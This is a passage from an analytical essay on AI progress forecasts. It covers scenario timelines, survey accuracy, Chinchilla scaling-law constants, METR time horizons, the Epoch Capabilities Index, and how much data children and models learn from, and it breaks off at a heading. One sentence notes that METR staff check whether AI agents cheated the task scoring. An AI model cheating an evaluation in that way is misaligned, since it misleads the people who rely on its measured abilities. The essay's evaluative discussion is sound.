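Lifland and Kokotajlo then combined the multipliers. Averaging over categories of prediction puts the overall pace at 58 to 66 percent, depending on the method. Individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but the two forecasters consider them a worse indicator than the categories. Five months later, in July 2026, their preliminary analysis of more data put the overall pace at about 75 percent, a change about as large as the difference between the two ways of averaging.

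Some of the multipliers are also debatable. METR's coding time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

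In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The start of that year is 21 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the process would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

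Progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace means the scenario was too fast, but Kokotajlo's own median when it came out was already 2028, which this evidence suggests was roughly right. The evidence gives much less support to a 2025 forecast that put the same events in the 2040s.

### Do tests come early and real use late?

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as quickly as the fast forecasters predict, but useful only as quickly as the slow ones do. Mathematics and radiology fit this pattern. So do two forecasts that Planned Obsolescence published in January 2026, each given a 20 percent chance of coming true by the end of the year. One was that AI would write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and the other was that an AI system would organise a typical wedding for 100 guests. By August the first had come true,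 at least in spirit, and the second was nowhere near happening. The comparison is useful because the same person set both odds on the same day.

A survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, fits the idea much less well. They predicted several figures for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

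| What they predicted | Median forecast | Result | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
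| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | About 1.4 points too high |

Forecasters in this survey underestimated revenue by the largest proportion, while test scores were not especially ahead of the forecasts. Revenue measures use, and customers were paying for AI long before it could take over a whole job. An outdated starting figure explains some of the underestimate. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even if the forecasters had started from $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

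The 2016 survey also contradicts the idea that AI passes tests earlier than forecast. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* checked 32 narrow tasks in February 2023 and counted 10 as done, when the surveyed researchers had expected about 9. The totals were close because two kinds of mistake cancelled out. AI had done only four of the eight tasks whose median forecast date had passed. The other four were folding laundry and three video-game tasks, and winning at a video game is about as well defined as a test can be. AI had also done six tasks that the researchers expected later. Five of those involved language or code, such as transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions.

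So the subject seems to matter more than whether the task is a test. Language, code and mathematics came earlier than forecast, while work in the physical world came later. Games were late too, though perhaps only because no leading laboratory bothered with some of them, as *Scoring forecasts* suggests about Angry Birds. The late Atari task is more interesting because it measures human-like learning. The researchers had given even odds that by 2021 a system would beat novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, but nobody had publicly done it by February 2023.

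Technologies other than AI can also be slow to deploy. Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Driverless taxis face similar delays, since someone has to build the machines and get permission to use them.

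### Which forecasts people remember

Lists of failed predictions are a biased sample. Writers repeat Simon's prediction because it was bold and wrong, and rarely quote a colleague who said it would take a century. Some of the famous examples are also disputed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky later said it had misquoted him.

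The list of early arrivals is biased towards forecasts that were too slow. If a 2023 forecast gave 2045 for a milestone, AI may already have reached it, but nobody can tell whether the forecast was too fast until 2045. So the only long-range forecasts in recent surveys with a result so far are those for milestones that AI reached early, and this would be true even if researchers were right on average. A fairer method is to pick a date and score every forecast at that date, including those for events that had not happened. This is why the 2016 survey is more useful than its age suggests.

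Tests also bias forecasts, because people design them to be hard for current models. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far out of reach. When scores start near zero, a forecaster has much more room to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

People also choose whether to forecast. In 2023, Steinhardt was surprised that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, since he had thought the opposite a year earlier. He suspected that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than the colleagues he had heard talking in hallways. He also thought that people try harder when a question is formal and has money attached. The good record of registered experts may therefore be a poor guide to what a typical researcher believes.

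### Should the early arrivals move today's dates?

Moving every forecast earlier in proportion to past misses does not work, as the 2023 survey shows. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about three, so their estimate was too long by a factor of nearly nine. Dividing the 24 years they gave for high-level machine intelligence by the same factor would put its arrival in the summer of 2026, but it did not arrive then.

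The researchers were wrong about the order of advances as well as their speed. They expected machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, three years before AI could solve a famous open problem. Instead, AI solved the problem while it still could not do many ordinary tasks. The proof is therefore good evidence that reasoning has advanced much faster than researchers expected, but weaker evidence about tasks that need hands or months of dealing with other people.

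Moving all the 2016 forecasts earlier by the same factor would also have made them less accurate. *Scoring forecasts* gives them a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25. If the researchers had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, their score would have been 0.29. That calculation dates from early 2023, before most of the surprises in mathematics, and its rounding is crude, but it still seems wrong to adjust the forecasts for all tasks alike.

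Several milestones that arrived early may also share one cause. A method that makes models better at checkable mathematics will raise scores on contest problems, olympiads and open research questions together. Someone who counts these as separate surprises will move their forecast dates too much earlier. Planned Obsolescence found that AI was reaching its 2026 milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, but did not automatically raise its odds of more extreme events. Its milestones had to be easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

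Forecasters' accuracy over the last few years doesn't yet help us choose among their dates for general AI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Sarma and colleagues say the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated anyone is.

The case for revising old forecasts is stronger than the case for revising recent ones. The researchers who forecast 2047 did not know about the Olympiad gold or the Riemann proof, so their dates for anything that mainly requires reasoning should now be much earlier. A forecaster who made a prediction in November 2026 had already seen most of this evidence, and changing the date because of it would count it twice.

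Individually, participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and most of them would have done well to use it. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, and it would have missed the jump on MATH completely. But many of the people who underestimated Cybench in 2025 erred by reasoning that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in scores that they already had.

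## What do the trends in large-scale deep learning show?

The test scores that forecasters extrapolate depend on an older and steadier trend in the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts the next token. As networks and their training data grow, the loss falls so regularly that researchers can describe it with a formula, called a scaling law.

### A formula for prediction error

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

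L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

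The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues reported were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data on 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
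| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The program that searched for the original constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. Rounding in the published version made the fit even worse. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported that one exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later confirmed from another chart that the range should be more than forty times as wide.

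The main finding still holds after the correction. Developers with more computation should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so with a hundred times the computation they should use about ten times as many of each. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by two other methods and had tested it by training a model called Chinchilla. It used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. With the corrected constants, Gopher's penalties are 0.050 for size and 0.132 for data, and Chinchilla's are 0.081 and 0.075, so Chinchilla's total is about 0.026 lower.

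The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. Ten times the computation, split equally, gives about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, which cuts both penalties by about a third. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining penalties by about a third again, and no amount of computation reduces E.

### What lower error promises

A loss lower by 0.026 means the model gives the correct next token about 2.6 percent more probability on average. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula gives no way to predict those seven points from the loss alone.

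Gains in ability can also be very uneven. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317 by changing how they trained it. The model improved by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but by only 2.2 on SciQ, a science test, and did not improve on two of the eight measures. Many of the tokens whose prediction improved most were ordinary ones, such as "and", "of" or a comma, in places where the preceding text was unusual.

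Loss does not directly measure reasoning. It is an average over every token, and the step on which a proof depends may be only a handful of tokens among thousands. Lower loss makes a model better at something, which so far has usually included useful abilities, but the scaling formula does not predict which abilities will improve. The formula also describes only pretraining, and much of the recent progress came from work done after that stage.

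### What has driven the gains since 2022

Developers have continued to increase computation. Together, the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues for cheaper hardware and higher spending imply that computation grows about 3.75-fold per year, or tenfold every 21 months. If all of this growth went into pretraining, the formula predicts that the penalties would shrink by about a third every 21 months.

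A growing share of computation goes into reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes this as turning computation into data, because the model attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times and learns to predict its correct attempts, much as it learned to predict text from the internet.

Developers also let models reason for longer when answering. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so each answer takes more computation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models with other models on four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The study cannot show how much of this came from longer reasoning, because developers also began using reinforcement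 learning more heavily over the same few months.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. But only about a year of earlier data was available for comparison, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

Finally, developers pay experts for examples. They need these because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model already gives some of the time. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reward. Patel points to job advertisements for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write template market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the companies supplying this data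 earn billions of dollars a year.

### Better data or better algorithms?

Patel thinks that data accounts for most of the progress, and his main evidence is how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI found that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but cannot see its architecture or training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up should be harder if those tricks were driving progress.

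This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effects of data and algorithms very well. A rival who trains on a model's answers also benefits from whatever algorithms made those answers good. Methods also spread through publications and staff who change employers. Reinforcement learning involves both data and algorithms, since it is an algorithm that produces data.

The value of an algorithm is also hard to measure because it can depend on the size of the model. For example, before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the formula for how much data to use, developers usually trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever the size of the network. According to the corrected formula, that is the right amount for a model with 15 billion parameters, so the correction brought no improvement at that size. But to match Chinchilla's loss with only 300 billion tokens, a developer would need about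 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times the computation. The exact multiple depends on uncertain constants, but a researcher who tested the correction only on small models would have missed most of its value.

Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment. Their training method, which hides random parts of the text while the model learns, lowered the loss by about 0.006 in a network with 72 million parameters but by about 0.03 in their two largest networks. They also showed that an apparent advance can come from a weak comparison. When text was scarce, a type of model that fills in hidden words seemed better than the standard type, with a lower loss (3.60 against 3.88). Both improved with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and the standard type then had the lower loss (3.42 against 3.48).

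Forecasts built on effective compute multiply the gains from algorithms by the gains from hardware as if the two were independent. If many algorithms help only in larger models, slower growth in computing power would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and so delay human-like AI by more than those forecasts predict.

The answer also affects what kind of progress to expect. If Patel is right, AI will improve fastest at skills for which someone can pay experts or write an automatic check, and each new skill will need its own data. Better learning algorithms could improve many skills at once.

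### METR's time horizons

A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do, so forecasters prefer measures of ability, most often METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a model with a harness that gives it tools, then tries each task six times. Staff check whether the agent cheated the scoring in any attempt.

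METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

and the constants a and b are chosen to match the agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which the probability is one half, which is where log t equals a/b.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long they take the agent, which usually finishes several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

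The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its current figures for the older models differ from these.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
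| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later. METR found a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and got halfway to her median. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

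Since then the strongest models have become too capable for the test to measure well. METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit, although the results looked consistent with the existing trend. In observations published in November, METR (2026) judged a later version, Mythos 5.2, to be "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks.

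Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review* coverage, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

The exact time horizons on the curve deserve little confidence. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, which often makes the horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. Changing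 the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent.

*How to game the METR plot* is blunter about sample size, objecting to large conclusions drawn from just 14 tasks. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed all those lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down and put the model's horizon at 59 minutes.

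The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for the people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

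Equal multiples of human time may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so part of the growth between them was within the range where difficulty barely changes. The rise from one hour to twelve over the following year was entirely above that range, so it is more impressive than the same multiple would have been earlier.

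### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests into one number so that models can be compared even when they have not all taken the same ones. It relies on item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI sets out the calculation for a companion index of mathematics. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

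P = 1 / (1 + e^−a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If a_j is 1, a model one unit better has a 73 percent chance. The computer finds the abilities and difficulties that together fit all the results best, and Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

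Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI in November 2026. METR also used the ECI to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and this estimate led forecasters to move their dates to 2027. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and its interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

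Outsiders also cannot check METR's explanation that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Unlike an hour of human work, a point on the ECI has no natural meaning, so gaining twice as many points a year does not mean that a model becomes twice as useful each year. The index also has the strengths and gaps of its component tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

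### How far can the lines be extended?

The best argument for extending these trends is that they have continued so far. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of growth levelling off. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

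Even if the trend continues, the dates it implies vary widely. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and the target is a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that target would take 7.4 doublings. Models would get there in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in autumn 2028 if it doubles every 131 days, and in early 2030 if it doubles every 196 days. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's own horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, adds a spread of 11 months even at the fastest rate.

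Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following months. Several curves that bend upwards did well, as did a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, so the comparison also does not establish how fast progress is now accelerating.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation. A company that uses 1 percent of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without buying more chips. A company that uses 50 percent can only double it, and after that reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total computation. The acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 counts against this prediction so far, though AI's help with research could be hiding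 a slowdown caused by this limit.

The finite supply of human text is a more basic limit. Under the corrected formula, computation that grows 3.75-fold a year requires about 1.9 times as much text each year, and the amount people write does not grow that fast. Xu and colleagues expect developers to respond by training larger models on the same text several times. They found that the usual formula fits poorly in those conditions. Under that formula, a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount, but in their experiments the increase was greater for larger models.

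Better training helps, but only somewhat. Xu and colleagues' method was worth about 1.3 times as much text, which would cover roughly five months of growth at that rate. Their models were also tiny by current standards and read at most 400 million different tokens, so the benefit at full scale is unknown. The stronger reply is that text is no longer the only source of training data. Reinforcement learning produces new examples for as long as a developer can afford the computation and has problems with checkable answers. The text limit therefore threatens progress in mathematics and code much less than progress in work that nobody can score automatically. (Whether larger models could get by with far less text is a separate matter.)

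This leads to the objection that the tests favour checkable work. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used. In the November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

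Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between horizons inferred from the ECI and figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. He defines a horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best model available on September 1, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. But this comparison uses different models. When Naam compares comparable models, the inferred horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure.

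Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. Critics of Naam's essay have suggested that some internal tasks may be impossible. If more than one in five were, no model could succeed on 80 percent of them. METR also never presented its horizons as a measure of ordinary jobs. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

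If horizons in messy work were growing at the same rate, a large gap in level would only delay the dates. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 15 months at 89 days each. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. On designing evaluations, Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated lines. If that continues, the gap will widen and the delay will be much longer than 15 months. Four months at one company is too short a record to show whether it will, and METR's Matt Putz expects that it will stay difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

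The last difficulty is that models can become too good for a test to measure. Once a model can do nearly every task in a set, a slightly better model and a vastly better one get almost the same score. In the ECI's formula, a model four units above a question's difficulty answers correctly 98 percent of the time, and a model six units above it does less than two percentage points better. Better tests can tell such models apart, and METR has now added longer tasks, but these are expensive because someone has to find out how long each takes a person. Near the top of a test, even fast progress barely raises the score, so a score that has stopped rising there is no evidence that AI has stopped improving.

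## How much more data do models need than people, and does it matter?

The models behind these trends were trained on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime. A child hears about 100 million words by age 12, while the largest models were trained on tens of trillions of tokens, perhaps hundreds of trillions, which is roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. (A token is on average slightly shorter than a word, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) Researchers disagree about what causes the gap and whether machines have to close it before they can do most human work.

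### How many words?

The human figures are extrapolations, because nobody has counted every word a child hears up to the age of 12. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives rough bounds. The people around a child produce about a million words a month in a talkative home and about 100,000 in a home with little talk, which adds up to 60 million and 6 million words by the age of five. Someone who also reads two or three books a week may reach 400 million words by 20.

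Home recordings fit Frank's bounds. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) analyses video and audio of eight infants, recorded at home for 12 to 14 hours a day during most of each child's first 1,000 days. The speech near each child totalled 6 to 27 million words. Frank's bounds give 3 to 32 million for the median recording period of 960 days.

The usual round figure of 100 million words is close to what a child hears by 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets 200 million tokens by adulthood, which is about right for someone awake 16 hours a day for 18 years.

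The best figures for models come from developers who publish their token counts. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several of these figures, although it argues that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5, little talk at home | 6 million | Frank |
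| Child of 5, a lot of talk at home | 60 million | Frank |
| Child of 12 or 13 | About 100 million | The Transmitter |
| Young adult | About 200 million | Patel |
| Keen reader of 20 | Up to 400 million | Frank |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | *Dissolving* |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | *Dissolving* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | *Dissolving* |
| Frontier models | Tens to hundreds of trillions | Patel |

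Llama 4 Scout was trained on 400,000 times as much language as the 12-year-old hears, and 100,000 times as much as the keen reader takes in. The upper end of Patel's range for frontier models is an estimate, because the leading companies keep their totals secret. In 2023 Frank estimated that GPT-3 and Chinchilla used 1,000 to 100,000 times as much data as people do, but developers have used much more data since.

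These figures show how much data models get, which is more than they need. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers deliberately train on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of a training budget, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run than a larger one. A frontier model also learns things no child does, such as tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. Frank warns that researchers usually give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. So the table doesn't show how much text a current design would need just to match a 12-year-old.

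Similar gaps exist outside language. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, started from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. *Dissolving* estimates that it then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. People can become competitive in well under a year.

Patel's other example is driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. He says that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training, Tesla and Waymo have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. That seems about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. Driving that far at 30 miles an hour would take 3,600 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads would take only about 70 times the teenager's waking life, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

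### Did evolution do the pretraining?

The most common explanation is that evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts with random parameters. Frank describes two versions of this idea. Infants may be born with basic concepts of objects, agents and events, or with a brain structure that picks up such concepts very quickly.

Patel replies that a genome is too small to contain a pretrained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes and a frontier model at terabytes. The genome is probably even smaller than he says, because 3 billion base pairs at two bits each take up only 0.75 gigabytes. He guesses that current frontier models have 5 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, a model that size would be almost 7,000 times as large as the genome.

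A genome does have room for a good way of learning. It could specify how brain cells change their connections and which drives, such as hunger or curiosity, determine what counts as success. Patel thinks evolution supplied something like this, and the computer scientist Jacob Andreas holds a similar view. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) quotes him as saying that whatever evolution gave infants "has very little to do with language" and concerns more general problems of reasoning and learning.

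If that is right, a compact, data-efficient way of learning exists and developers haven't found it, so evolution doesn't excuse the gap. Finding it could take a lot of resources, because evolution needed a whole lifetime for each trial. Some parts of it may be simple, though. *Dissolving* notes that agents with a built-in reward for novelty beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test, including some where earlier agents had failed because rewards are so rare.

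Patel also replies that if trillions of tokens of pretraining do make up for what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should learn new skills from as few examples as an educated adult does. An adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, but models still need examples from hundreds of experts for each skill.

*Dissolving* offers in-context learning as evidence against Patel's objection. A frontier model can read the documentation for unfamiliar software once and then use the software correctly. But this learning is temporary, and building a skill permanently into the parameters still takes many examples, so the evidence answers only half of the objection.

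### Counting what a child sees

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and some researchers argue that this sensory data closes the gap between the amount of data children and models receive. Whether it does depends almost entirely on how one counts sensory data.

In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain more than a petabyte of data, about 57 times as much as a large body of training text. *Dissolving* corrects several of his assumptions. For example, he assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries 80 bits per second, but measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10. The corrected total for a 12-year-old is 2.4 quadrillion bits. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much data as a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits of information per token.

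Patel counts the same experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is at least a thousand times less. The two estimates treat repetition differently. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, calls the raw bit rate meaningless because most of what reaches the eyes is predictable from what came just before. Gwern adds that an image amounts to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child saw one completely new image every second, at 300 tokens each, 12 years of waking life would provide 60 billion tokens. That is within Patel's range, and one new image a second seems high for a child who spends much of the day in the same few rooms.

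Blind people provide better evidence than either calculation. In a comment on the LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalls that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at things that require sight. If losing that data has so little effect, it can't explain much of the gap. Byrnes adds that a fair count of a model's data would include the images it trained on.

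Patel makes a similar but weaker argument about deaf people, who he says take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He cites no measurements, and a deaf child whose family signs fluently may take in as much language as a hearing child.

The senses could still matter because they teach children about the things words refer to. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at one already knows about animals, legs and stripes, and only has to attach a name. A model trained only on text must work out what a zebra is from the words that appear near "zebra". Blind children can learn about things through touch and hearing, so the fact that they learn language doesn't count against this idea.

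Children also choose much of their own data. In a study that Rebecca Saxe described at MIT, 144 babies watched animated animals and looked longer at new ones, in a pattern that matched a statistical model of sensible exploration. Gwern accepts that choosing well could in theory account for the entire gap, but doubts that children choose that well. Gwern points out that they watch the same video hundreds of times, and recalls spending weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit because the sound was funny. One childhood memory is weak evidence against an experiment, but the babies' preference for new animals doesn't show that choosing data well lets children learn from 100,000 times less of it.

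### What players already know

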